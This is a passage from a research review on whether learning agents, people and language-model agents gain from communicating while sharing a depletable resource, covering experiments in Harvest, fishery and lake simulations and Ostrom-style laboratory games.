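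Xiang and colleagues attribute the small differences in Harvest to the game, in which they regard every agent as having an incentive to harvest sustainably. Guo and colleagues found something similar in Commons Harvest, though there the risk that others would defect still gave agents a reason to overpick.

Some later papers on the two games don't test influence. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compares its method with plain and inequity-averse agents in groups of two. In experiments by Willis and colleagues, groups that small kept the orchard productive without help. Zhabinets's master's thesis at Nazarbayev University, *Balancing of personal and group goals for agents using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is sometimes relevant to work with PPO in these games, but it tests a penalty for unequal rewards.

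### Rewarding influence that leads somewhere new

*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann et al., 2025) is the nearest successor to the message design, though it uses a different game. It gave agents a communication channel and rewarded them for using it to steer one another toward unfamiliar states. Unlike the original influence reward, this reward also takes into account the state the listener ends up in.

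The researchers tested it with four PPO agents in a task called Consume/Explore. An agent can collect a modest reward right away or explore in the hope of a larger one later. An agent that sees only part of the environment can easily get stuck on the modest reward. Agents with the new reward and the channel did better than agents without them.

It is hard to tell how much the messages contributed to the improvement. The researchers trained each method only three times. The agents in the comparison apparently had no communication channel, so the improvement could have come from the curiosity part of the reward or from the larger network. A group with the same reward but scrambled symbols would have separated these effects from the effect of the messages.

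The reward also seems a poor fit for Harvest, at least once agents know the map. A well-kept orchard looks much the same at step 900 as at step 100, so agents would receive little reward for persuading others to keep it that way. A bare patch might even count as novel the first few times agents see one. In Consume/Explore, the group's problem is that agents don't look for something better, whereas agents in Harvest start with plenty of apples and have to avoid using them up. Novelty might still help early in training, or on a map where some patches are hard to find.

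### Sustainable harvests without messages

Other researchers have improved harvests without giving agents a way to communicate. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) changed how each agent learns from its moves. Their method is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its own behavior affects what the others learn to do.

The method relies on a quantity called the advantage, which is how much better a move is for an agent than what it could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Duque and colleagues replaced agent A's advantage with

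A* = A₀ + βγSB

A₀ is the ordinary advantage of A's current move. S is the sum of A's earlier advantages in the episode, with recent ones weighted more heavily. B is the advantage of the other agent's current move. γ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of the extra term.

Suppose A eats the last apple of a patch. The advantage is 0.5 for A and −0.4 for the other agent, with β at 1 and γ at 0.99. If the episode has gone better than A expected, so that S is 2, then A* is 0.5 − 0.79 = −0.29, and A becomes less likely to eat the apple. If it has gone worse than expected and S is −2, A* is 1.29, and A becomes even more likely to eat it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat.

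With more than two agents, B is the sum of everyone else's advantages, so the extra term can't distinguish the agent that stripped a patch from the one that spared it. As a result, A becomes more or less cooperative toward the group as a whole.

The researchers tested Advantage Alignment in the Open variant of Commons Harvest, with seven players. Five were copies of the trained agent, and two were bots that pick without restraint. Scores are scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and a standard agent trained for a billion steps gets 1. Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 across the two test scenarios, compared with 0.94 for the best of the other methods. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may have done much worse. In the games they illustrate, the trained agents kept two of the six patches alive for longer than the other methods' agents did, but didn't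 save the whole orchard from the bots.

The weight β had a large effect on how agents behaved.

- At 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as possible.
- At 1, agents guarded a patch, zapped anyone who approached, and picked from it with moderate restraint. This version earned the score of 1.63.
- At 2, most runs produced agents that moved around in a fixed rotation and ate only some of the apples on each patch.

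The best score therefore came partly from the beam, as did the recovery in Perolat and colleagues' orchard. The rotating agents, which used no symbols, are the better example of restraint.

The agents had other help, though, because during training the method uses information about how well the other agents are doing, which separate owners might not want to reveal. The agents also trained mostly against copies of themselves. Five players used the current network and two used older versions, so when one of the five learned to leave part of a patch alone, the other four learned it at the same moment. Jaques and colleagues' harvesters could not learn this way because each had its own network.

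*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* describes a method that avoids the first of these requirements. Its agents care about how others are doing but never see the others' rewards. They apparently estimate those rewards from what they have learned about the value of their own situations. In Commons Harvest, agents without memory collected 646 apples and agents with memory collected 482, compared with 187 for plain PPO. So the influence reward is no longer unusual in working without access to other agents' rewards.

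These results show that agents can harvest more sustainably without a communication channel, but they leave open whether one would help. Warnings could save a guard the time it spends zapping visitors, if visitors understood them and stayed away. Agents that see only part of the map could also use reports about the rest.

Advantage Alignment might make such reports easier to learn, because when the episode has gone well for the sender, training also favors moves that come at a good time for the others. If the same adjustment applied to the choice of symbols, a sender would have more reason to be accurate. Researchers could test this by training two groups of agents with Advantage Alignment and a channel, scrambling the symbols in one group, and checking whether the other keeps more patches alive.

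## Do signals with fixed or separately trained content work better?

Chauhan and Bera's agents did much better with a scripted sender than with one that had to invent its own symbols. Other researchers have also removed the need to invent symbols, by fixing the meaning of messages with rules, by training messages on a separate task such as describing what the sender sees, or by showing all agents a common signal that none of them sends. Agents find such signals easier to use, but in all these designs they no longer choose what to say, so the experiments can't show whether a self-interested harvester would choose to share the same information.

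### Gossip about who overpicks

*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) puts ten agents in Harvest and has each keep an opinion of every other agent, on a scale from −1 to +1. The researchers wrote the rules the agents use to judge each other.

- An agent gets a bad mark for eating one of the last two apples in the observer's view, and a good mark for standing next to such an apple and leaving it.
- If the observer sees no apples at all, every agent in its view gets a bad mark.
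- An agent gets a bad mark for firing the beam at another agent whose reputation isn't negative. Firing at one with a negative reputation has no effect on the shooter's standing.

Each mark moves the observer's opinion part of the way toward −1 or +1. The marks can be unfair. An observer sees only five squares in each direction, so what looks like the last two apples may be the edge of a full patch. An agent that walks into a bare area gets the same bad mark as the agents that stripped it.

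When agents gossip, which they do at every step, agent A replaces its opinion of C with the average opinion of C among all agents within a certain distance, including A. The researchers compared a distance of 0, which keeps opinions private, with a distance of 5 and with no limit. Each agent sees another in yellow if its opinion of that agent is zero or higher, and in red if it is negative. Agents therefore don't have to work out a code, but they still have to learn how to respond to a red neighbor.

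The table shows how the groups ended up after 10,000 episodes, averaged over ten training runs.

| | No reputation | Private opinions | Shared within a distance of 5 | Shared with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return per agent | about 50 | above 110 | above 110 | above 110, and the highest |
| Sustainability | about 260 | higher, but very uneven between runs | higher still | highest |
| Equality | about the same as with private opinions | high | high | lowest |
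| Share of beam hits on agents with a bad reputation | lowest | higher | about the same as with private opinions | highest |

The return for agents without reputations reached about 67 early in training and then fell to about 50 as they learned to strip the orchard. All the groups with reputations were also more peaceful than these agents. Wu and Silva suggest that full sharing lowers equality because all the other agents recognize one with a bad reputation and keep removing it from the game, which leaves it little chance to repair its reputation.

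Most of the rise from 50 to 110 probably has little to do with gossip. The training program also adds each agent's reputation, which is the average of the other nine agents' recent opinions of it, to its reward at every step. Over a 1,000-step episode, a steady reputation of 0.2 adds 200 points, more than the agent gets from apples. Agents with reputations therefore have a different goal from those without, and they may spare apples mainly because restraint directly increases their reward. The group with private opinions had this reward too, and also collected more than 110 apples per agent. Only a comparison between that group and the sharing groups shows what sharing adds, which was a more sustainable harvest, more consistent results between runs, and a somewhat higher return.

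Even this comparison mixes two effects, because sharing also changes the reward. Suppose only one agent sees C stripping patches, but sees it many times. With private opinions, that agent's opinion of C falls toward −1 while the other eight stay at 0, so C's reputation can't fall below −0.11. With full sharing, each sighting lowers the average, everyone adopts the new average, and the next sighting lowers it further. C's reputation then drifts toward −1, and the penalty in its reward becomes up to nine times as large. To isolate the effect of the information, the researchers could compute every group's reward from private opinions and use the shared ones only for the colors. They would also have to change the beam rule, which uses the target's overall reputation even in the private group.

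Wu and Silva also tested 15 agents in a prisoner's dilemma, in groups of five that changed every round. Agents with reputations cooperated about 95 per cent of the time, however widely they shared opinions, while agents without reputations defected. The test did not include agents with private opinions, and the reputation reward could explain the result by itself. An agent that defects among cooperators gains 1 point per round from the game, but it loses 2 if its reputation falls from +1 to −1, which leaves it worse off than if it had cooperated.

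The agents can't lie, because the program forms and shares their opinions automatically. Wu and Silva assume truthful communication and leave false accusations to future work. Agents in Harvest would have an incentive to make such accusations, because once A had made C appear red to everyone, others could remove C without hurting their own reputations.

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), agents could not slander each other, because the game itself showed each agent a list of how much all five had recently cleaned. The game was a version of Cleanup in which agents lost reward for cleaning less than the group average, and lost a little for cleaning more. They cleaned more and collected more apples than agents in an anonymous version, where everyone else had the same color and the list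 was corrupted. They also took turns cleaning the river, as people did in the same game. Corrupting the list kept the networks the same size, which makes the anonymous version a better control than one without the list. But agents computed their penalties from the list, so corrupting it changed their rewards as well as their information.

### Messages that describe the sender's view

A message can also get its content from a training task that doesn't use reward. Lin and colleagues gave each agent an autoencoder, a pair of small networks in which one compresses the features of the agent's current view into a short string of symbols and the other tries to rebuild those features from the string. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt features, which pushes the string to keep as much information as it can about what the agent sees. The agent broadcasts this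 string, and the others receive it at the next step. Reward trains only the agent's moves, including how it responds to strings from others.

Each agent had its own networks, and two agents could use different strings for the same thing. On three tasks, Lin and colleagues compared these agents with agents that learned messages from reward, with and without the signaling and listening losses of Eccles and colleagues.

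- In the photograph game, two agents tell each other what their pictures show.
- In the door task, two agents on a grid get a point if the red door opens before the blue one. If the blue door opens first, the episode ends and they get nothing. Each agent sees only a 3 × 3 area.
- In the goal task, three agents search a larger grid for the same square. Each earns a point for reaching it and another when all three have arrived.

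| | Photographs, average reward | Doors, average reward | Goal, average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Messages learned from reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| The same with added losses | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Messages from the autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

The results are averages over ten training runs with 100 test episodes each. Messages learned from reward helped little, if at all, while agents using the autoencoder nearly solved the door task. When the researchers grouped the messages from that task by similarity, one cluster matched situations where the red door was open. When the red door opened, the agent that went on to open the blue door acted much less randomly.

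Lin and colleagues then let reward influence the messages by training a second network to choose messages based on the autoencoder's output. Agents did worse in two tasks and about the same in the goal task. The researchers suspect that the reward gave the networks conflicting corrections. All the agents benefited from the same outcome in these tasks, so the drop in performance can't have come from a motive to deceive. In a shared orchard, reward could also harm the messages by giving agents that motive.

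The gain over agents without a channel may partly come from better features. Toquebiau and colleagues found that learning to describe prey helped agents even if they never sent a description, and learning to rebuild a view could help in the same way. A group that trains the autoencoder but receives scrambled messages would show the size of this effect. The agents with reward-trained messages also had an autoencoder and still did worse, which suggests that message content mattered. But the conflicting corrections might also have made those agents worse at choosing moves.

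An agent can't lie with these messages or keep quiet, because its reward has no effect on them. Lin and colleagues warn that their method may fail where agents need to be selective about what they share, and they haven't tested it against agents that would mislead others. A harvester would broadcast every full patch it found, and its rivals could then eat the apples it was sparing.

The messages also wouldn't reveal the harvester's plans. The autoencoder encodes only the agent's current view, so an agent about to strip a patch and one about to spare it would send the same string if they saw the same thing.

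### Sharing features inside a predictive model

A sender's view gives little information about what other agents will do next, so a message might be more useful if it were trained to help with prediction. *CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) used agents with a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen in the game. An agent with a good model can practise on imagined episodes, so it needs less experience of the real game. But its predictions are less accurate if other agents affect what happens next, because it doesn't see what they see.

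In CoDreamer, agents within range of one another exchange two sets of features, which are lists of numbers. Their world models exchange features trained to improve predictions, including predictions of reward. The networks that choose moves exchange features trained to increase the reward itself. Turning off one exchange at a time therefore directly compares messages trained for prediction with messages trained for reward.

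None of the four Melting Pot games in the test was a harvest game. They were Daycare, where a parent has to work out which fruit a child wants; Cooperative Mining, where agents can dig up iron alone but need a partner for gold; and two versions of Collaborative Cooking. Toledo and Prorok also replaced individual rewards with the sum of everyone's rewards, which would have removed the conflict of interest even in Commons Harvest and left only a coordination problem.

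With four runs per game, agents that exchanged both prediction-trained and reward-trained features scored highest. Agents that exchanged only prediction-trained features scored slightly lower, followed by those that exchanged only reward-trained features and then those that exchanged neither. The uncertainty ranges of the top two overlapped widely, so adding reward-trained features to prediction-trained ones may not have helped.

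Results elsewhere varied with how much the agents needed one another's information. In a small test game, each agent had to guess a number that depended 30 per cent on its own input and 70 per cent on the average of its neighbors' inputs. Prediction-trained features helped a lot, while reward-trained features alone did worse than no communication. In three simulated robot tasks, prediction-trained features alone lowered the scores, and agents that exchanged both kinds of features did about as well as agents that exchanged neither.

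Turning off an exchange also removes the network layers that process the features, so part of the gain may come from a larger network. Toledo and Prorok suggest that in Melting Pot the shared features let agents know what their teammates are planning. That would be close to what a harvester needs to know, but the scores can't confirm it. Confirming it would require checking whether the features predict a teammate's later moves better than the agent's own observations do.

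Agents can't lie here either, because they all run copies of the same networks, which produce the features automatically. As with DIAL, harvesters with separate owners would have little reason to accept this arrangement, because they would have to train one model on everyone's experience and each would give its rivals better forecasts of where the apples will be.

### A signal that no agent sends

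Agents can also coordinate using a signal that has no content. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) compare this to shepherds who graze their animals on particular days of the week. They simulated a fishery in which each agent repeatedly chooses how hard to fish, from 0 to 1. The catch grows with the agents' total effort and with the stock of fish, and the remaining fish then multiply. Each agent knows only its own last effort, its last catch, and the current value of a counter that all agents see. The counter counts from 1 to a maximum, then starts again, and has no connection with the fish. In the control groups, it never changed.

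One setting had four agents and so few fish that all four fishing at full effort could have emptied the fishery in one step. Without a working counter, they all fished all the time at about 40 per cent effort. By the model's equations, this catches about half the fish at every step and holds the stock at about 60 per cent of its natural level. With the counter, agents 1 and 3 fished when it showed 1 or 3, and agents 2 and 4 fished when it showed 2 or 4. Two agents at full effort would still have run the stock down in the long run, so they still had to limit their effort when taking turns. In another setting, two agents had a counter with three values. They took turns on the first two and both rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover.

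A counter could help harvesters in the same way. In the game with two unequal patches, A could go north on odd numbers and B on even ones. They would then take turns at the better patch without having to propose anything or trust each other's messages.

The researchers ran the fishery with up to 64 agents and many levels of scarcity, and repeated each setting eight times.

- The total catch was 258 per cent higher on average with the counter, and 3,306 per cent higher in the best case. Percentages like these can be huge when the control group catches almost nothing, so they say little about a typical fishery. Once fish were plentiful, the gain fell below 10 per cent.
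- The range of scarcity levels at which the stock survived was 46 per cent wider on average.
- With eight agents, 61 per cent of them were nearly idle and 30 per cent were fishing hard at a typical step. Without the counter, 84 per cent fished at moderate effort.
- The counter didn't have to match the size of the group. With 32 agents, the catch rose by 263 per cent with 16 values and by 474 per cent with 48.

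Danassis and colleagues also adapted a metric called the causal influence of communication to measure how much the counter affected the agents' choices. The counter influenced them most when fish were scarce but the agents could still save them, and less as fish became more plentiful. Agents trained with PPO could use the counter, but agents trained with another algorithm, DDPG, exhausted the fishery with or without it.

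A working counter lets an agent keep time, so it can alternate between fishing and resting by itself, and lets agents match their timing to one another. The control with a constant signal removes both abilities. Giving each agent its own counter with a random starting point would separate their effects, because the agents could still keep time but couldn't agree on whose turn it was.

No agent sends the signal, so none can lie with it, but an agent can still fish out of turn. Danassis and colleagues relate their idea to the game-theory concept of a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following a common signal as long as the others do. One could test whether the learned turns have this property by training one agent further while keeping the other agents' policies fixed, and checking whether it learns to fish all the time.

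The result also makes messages in Harvest harder to interpret. All the agents receive the same list of symbols, so they could use the symbol sent by one agent, A, to decide whose turn it is to harvest, even if A picked it at random. The symbol would then predict what A does next, but only because A also followed it. To detect this, a researcher could replace the symbol in every agent's input, including A's. If A's own harvesting changes, A is following the symbol rather than using it to report a plan it already had. Turns would have to last longer in Harvest than in the fishery because agents need many steps to walk between patches.

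### The price of a usable signal

Separately trained messages did better than messages trained on reward in all three of Lin and colleagues' tasks and in most of Toledo and Prorok's comparisons, but all of these tasks were cooperative. The gossip and fishery studies involved competition for a shared resource, but neither included a channel with learned symbols. It is therefore still unknown whether any of these signals would beat learned symbols in Harvest.

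| | What fixes the content | What the agents give up |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | the researchers' rules for good and bad conduct | their own judgment of others, and any choice about what to report |
| Autoencoder messages | the task of rebuilding the sender's view | secrecy about the apples they see, and any way to state a plan |
| CoDreamer | the task of predicting the game, plus a common reward | separate networks and separate interests |
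| Common signal | nothing, until the agents form a habit around it | the ability to report anything new, such as a patch that has just thinned out |

Researchers could relax the assumption of honesty most easily in the gossip experiment, because the listeners there already understand the messages. At every step, each agent would also choose whether to pass on its true opinion of a neighbor or the opposite one, and would learn this choice from the apples it collects. If agents mostly told the truth and the orchard lasted, fixing the meaning of messages would have been enough. If they slandered one another until red and yellow no longer conveyed their real opinions, the success of honest gossip would have depended on the program that shared those opinions for them.

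## Do people and language-model agents gain from talking over a commons?

People and language models don't have to invent a code before they can talk, as harvesting agents do. Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary sentences. All three can gain by breaking a promise or misleading a rival. If talking didn't help people or language models, conflicting interests alone could explain why the communication channel in Harvest carries no information. In experiments, talking usually helps them, though by very different amounts.

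### Cheap talk around a shared pool

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) ran the classic laboratory test in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Eight students each received 10 tokens per round, or 25 in a second version, and divided them between a shared pool and a private investment that paid 5 units of laboratory money per token. If the group put E tokens into the pool, it paid out 23E − 0.25E², split in proportion to the tokens each student had put in. The group therefore earned 18E − 0.25E² more than if it had invested everything privately.

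This gain peaks at 324 when E is 36. But a student who cares only about their own earnings keeps adding tokens past that point, because most of the resulting loss falls on the other seven. If all eight do this, E settles at 64 and the gain is only 128, or 40 per cent of the maximum.

Some groups played ten rounds in silence and then talked face to face before each of the next 15. Their choices stayed anonymous, and nobody could enforce a promise. *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource* (Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, 2014) compiles the results, including those of groups that Ostrom and colleagues added in a 1994 book. The table gives the average gain as a percentage of the maximum. A negative figure means the students would have earned more by leaving the pool alone.

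| Rounds | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, silent throughout (3 groups) | 52 | 36 | 36 | 36 | |
| 10 tokens, talk from round 11 (4 groups) | 33 | 28 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| 25 tokens, silent throughout (3 groups) | −22 | −3 | 17 | 34 | |
| 25 tokens, talk from round 11 (6 groups) | 10 | −12 | 71 | 79 | 62 |

When students had 10 tokens each, talking solved the problem almost at once, even though a selfish student has no reason to keep a promise that the others believe. When they had 25, talking helped a lot but not reliably. Silent groups with 25 tokens also improved with practice, so talking can't account for the whole rise from −12 to 71.

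The payoffs may explain why the second version was harder. Suppose the students agree to put in an average of 4.5 tokens each, for a gain of about 40 each, and seven keep their word. With 10 tokens, the eighth does best by putting in all of them, which yields that student a gain of 76 and still leaves the group with 98 per cent of the maximum. With 25 tokens, the eighth does best by putting in about 20, which yields a gain of about 103 and reduces the group to 81 per cent. Cheating is both more tempting and more damaging with 25 tokens, so one broken promise is more likely to end the agreement.

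Groups that talked did even worse in a similar game run by Buckley and colleagues, in which groups of twelve students had 28 tokens each and used a text chat. They reached 65 per cent of the maximum in their first five rounds, but only 39 per cent in rounds 11 to 15, compared with 27 per cent for silent groups. The larger group, the text chat and the wider range of choices may each explain the worse result, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

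Ostrom and colleagues also let some students pay a fee to fine another student. According to *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010), fines without talk raised gross earnings, but the fees and fines cost more than the groups gained. Net earnings improved once students could also talk and decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. In a later experiment, however, reported in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, punishment didn't increase cooperation or yield, with or without talk, while informal agreements worked significantly better.

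### A harvest in real time

In the token game, each student makes one choice per round, and the pool never runs down. Janssen and colleagues built a game much closer to Harvest. Five people moved figures around a 29 × 29 grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back faster where more of them remained. Each period lasted four minutes and started with 210 tokens. A group could collect about 665 tokens by keeping the grid half full until shortly before the end, but little more than 210 by taking everything at once.

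The researchers ran 33 groups through six periods each. In three consecutive periods, depending on the group, participants could chat by text before the period began, pay one token during it to take two from someone else, or do both. In the other three periods they could do neither.

Groups that started without either option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and faster with practice. Talking slowed them down and, according to the researchers' statistical model, gained them about 109 tokens in the first period with chat and 143 in the third, against a base of 298. Participants discussed when and where to harvest, and often planned to harvest nothing for a set time so that the tokens could multiply. They also scolded those they considered free riders.

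The benefit of chatting lasted after the chat ended. Groups that had chatted before the first three periods did not collect significantly less in the next three, when they could not chat. Groups that could both chat and punish collected less afterwards, and the drop occurred where participants had used punishment. Janssen and colleagues think that punishing weakens an agreement.

Punishment without talk didn't raise the harvest. People who lost tokens but couldn't talk went on harvesting as before, whereas punished people who could talk slowed down. Janssen and colleagues suggest that a fine by itself is ambiguous, since it could be for harvesting too fast, too much, or in the wrong place. The beam in Harvest is just as ambiguous, but learning agents have thousands of episodes to work out what gets them hit, compared with the 12 minutes these people had.

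People used the chat to agree on a plan for the whole period before anyone moved. A Harvest agent sends one learned symbol per step while it is already picking, so the symbol would have to affect what others do hundreds of steps later to serve the same purpose.

### People and GPT-4 in Commons Harvest

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) tested people and language-model agents in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. The agents used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and received each view of the grid as a written description. The main text doesn't give the group sizes, which matter because Willis and colleagues found that small groups of learning agents can keep this orchard alive without help.

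Every group shared six apple trees with a bot that picked without restraint. The researchers also removed apples at random one, two or three times per episode, taking each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 but sparing any tree with only one left. Groups went through all nine combinations from mildest to harshest, so they had the most practice when conditions were worst.

In the groups with communication, people sent voice messages of up to ten seconds and pressed a key to mark each one as information, a question, a plan of their own, a proposal for the group, an agreement, or a comment on an agreement. The GPT-4 agents could send up to 50 words at every step, using the same six types.

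The researchers scored each group on four measures: apples on the grid, living trees, equality, and how long players went between apples. Each score compares an episode with a baseline that had no removals, and 1 means no loss. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so one bad result lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have a harmonic mean of 0.57 and an ordinary average of 0.81.

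People scored higher than GPT-4 agents throughout, and talking improved people's scores only modestly. The GPT-4 agents depended much more on messages. Without them, the agents' scores fell steeply as the removals became more severe. With messages, their scores held up in several intermediate conditions and dropped sharply only when removals were both frequent and large. Even with messages, the agents tended to strip the orchard by the end of the 250-step episodes.

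These scores are supposed to measure how well a group withstands shocks, but they use the same baseline for all four kinds of group. A group that always leaves more apples unharvested will therefore score higher even if the shocks hurt it just as much. People may have outscored GPT-4 mostly because they left more apples unharvested even without shocks.

Janssen's silent players emptied the grid in 90 seconds. One likely reason the silent players did so well here is that the researchers told them that a tree dies when someone takes its last apple, which gave each player a simple rule to follow without consulting anyone. In a longer, people-only test of 1,000 steps with slower regrowth, about 60 per cent of the trees survived whether or not the players could talk. Talk made the scores more even across the nine conditions, with none below 0.79, and helped most when the removals were severe.

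Most messages in both populations reported what the sender saw. People asked more questions, and GPT-4 agents used more of their messages to announce their own plans. Proposals and agreements were rare in both, whereas people in Janssen's chat rooms made plans. People who are steering and picking at the same time may have little attention left for bargaining. Of the messages in these experiments, the GPT-4 agents' announcements come closest to what a harvester would want to know from its neighbors, but the researchers didn't report whether the agents followed their announced plans or whether others changed course because of them.

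### Language models that share a lake

The earlier paper *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. In the lake version, the agents privately choose their catches each month, see what everyone took, and then have time to talk and bargain. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends for good.

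If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 15, 25 remain and grow to 50. A second month at that rate would empty the lake. Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested did badly. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs.

The researchers then removed the discussions for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of runs. They report that without talk these agents overused the resource by 22 per cent, where overuse is the share of catches above the sustainable level. Overuse averaged about 24 per cent for these models when they could talk, so the figure probably means a rise of 22 percentage points, which would nearly double the share of excessive catches.

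In the discussions, 54 per cent of utterances were negotiation, 45 per cent were information, and 1 per cent were excuses or punishment. GPT-4-turbo, one of the four models, classified the utterances. When it and a human both classified a sample using finer categories, they agreed on 72 per cent of it. The paper's introduction gives slightly different results, 21 per cent for overuse and 62 per cent for negotiation. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. An agent that had taken more than the others usually avoided discussing it.

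Part of the benefit of talking may come from sharing calculations rather than making promises. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, no model chose a sustainable one more than 30 per cent of the time. In another test, they added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much the group could take without shrinking the stock. Agents that could already talk then kept the resource from collapsing for four months longer on average. Many of them had apparently not worked out the limit, and in a discussion, an agent that has worked it out can tell the others.

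All four models in the no-talk test date from 2024 or earlier. Talk also helped in the Commons Harvest experiment, but that experiment used an even older model, so neither result shows how much today's models would gain. A model that can calculate the limit alone has less to learn from a discussion, though talking may still help it predict whether the others will respect that limit.

### The message or just more text?

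A message gives a language model more text to process before it acts, and the extra text alone can change its behavior. Lorè and colleagues tested for this in their two-player games by changing only the latest message in recorded games and calculating how likely each model was to switch actions from one round to the next. The table shows how many percentage points each text lowered that likelihood, compared with no message. Negative figures mean that the model became more likely to switch.

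| Text the model received | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The model's own message, labeled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labeled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Only Qwen became clearly steadier with a real message than with any unrelated text. For Falcon, unrelated text worked about as well. Even for Qwen, the partner's message may have contributed little, because Qwen's own words had the same effect when they were presented as the partner's, though the two players may often have written similar things.

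The last row shows that the choice of control matters. Nonsense from a partner made all four models less steady, so real messages can look valuable compared with nonsense even when they do no better than silence, as with Granite. Zhang and Emu prefer substitutes such as a real message from another game, which would at least make sense.

This result is about steadiness rather than cooperation, and it comes from small models in games without a shared resource. It still makes the two commons experiments with language models harder to interpret, because both compared talk with no talk at all. In Commons Harvest, the GPT-4 agents also stored every message, including their own, in long-term memory. They may have harvested better partly because they had written down their plans.

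### What these speakers bring besides words

Janssen and colleagues suggest that talking might help people learn how the resource behaves, change what they expect of one another, and coordinate their plans, and that it might create peer pressure or a sense of belonging to a group. An agent that learns only from the apples it collects and the fines it receives has no counterpart to peer pressure or belonging unless researchers build one in. People also come to the laboratory with habits of fairness and keeping their word. Language models have learned from human writing, which presumably includes many warnings about overfishing.

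The success of people and language-model agents shows that talking can help those who share a commons, even when individuals gain by cheating. Reinforcement-learning agents might not do as well if given a language, because they would still lack the norms and prior knowledge that these speakers have.

An experiment with people could separate the effect of a shared language from that of norms and an understanding of regrowth. Groups would play Janssen's game, but instead of chatting, they could send any of seven unlabeled symbols at any time. They would lose only their shared words. If they still emptied the grid in 90 seconds, the lack of a common language would be a serious obstacle even for well-meaning harvesters. If they managed nearly as well as the groups that chatted, most of the benefit would have come from what people already know and expect of each other, which Harvest agents would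 also have to learn.
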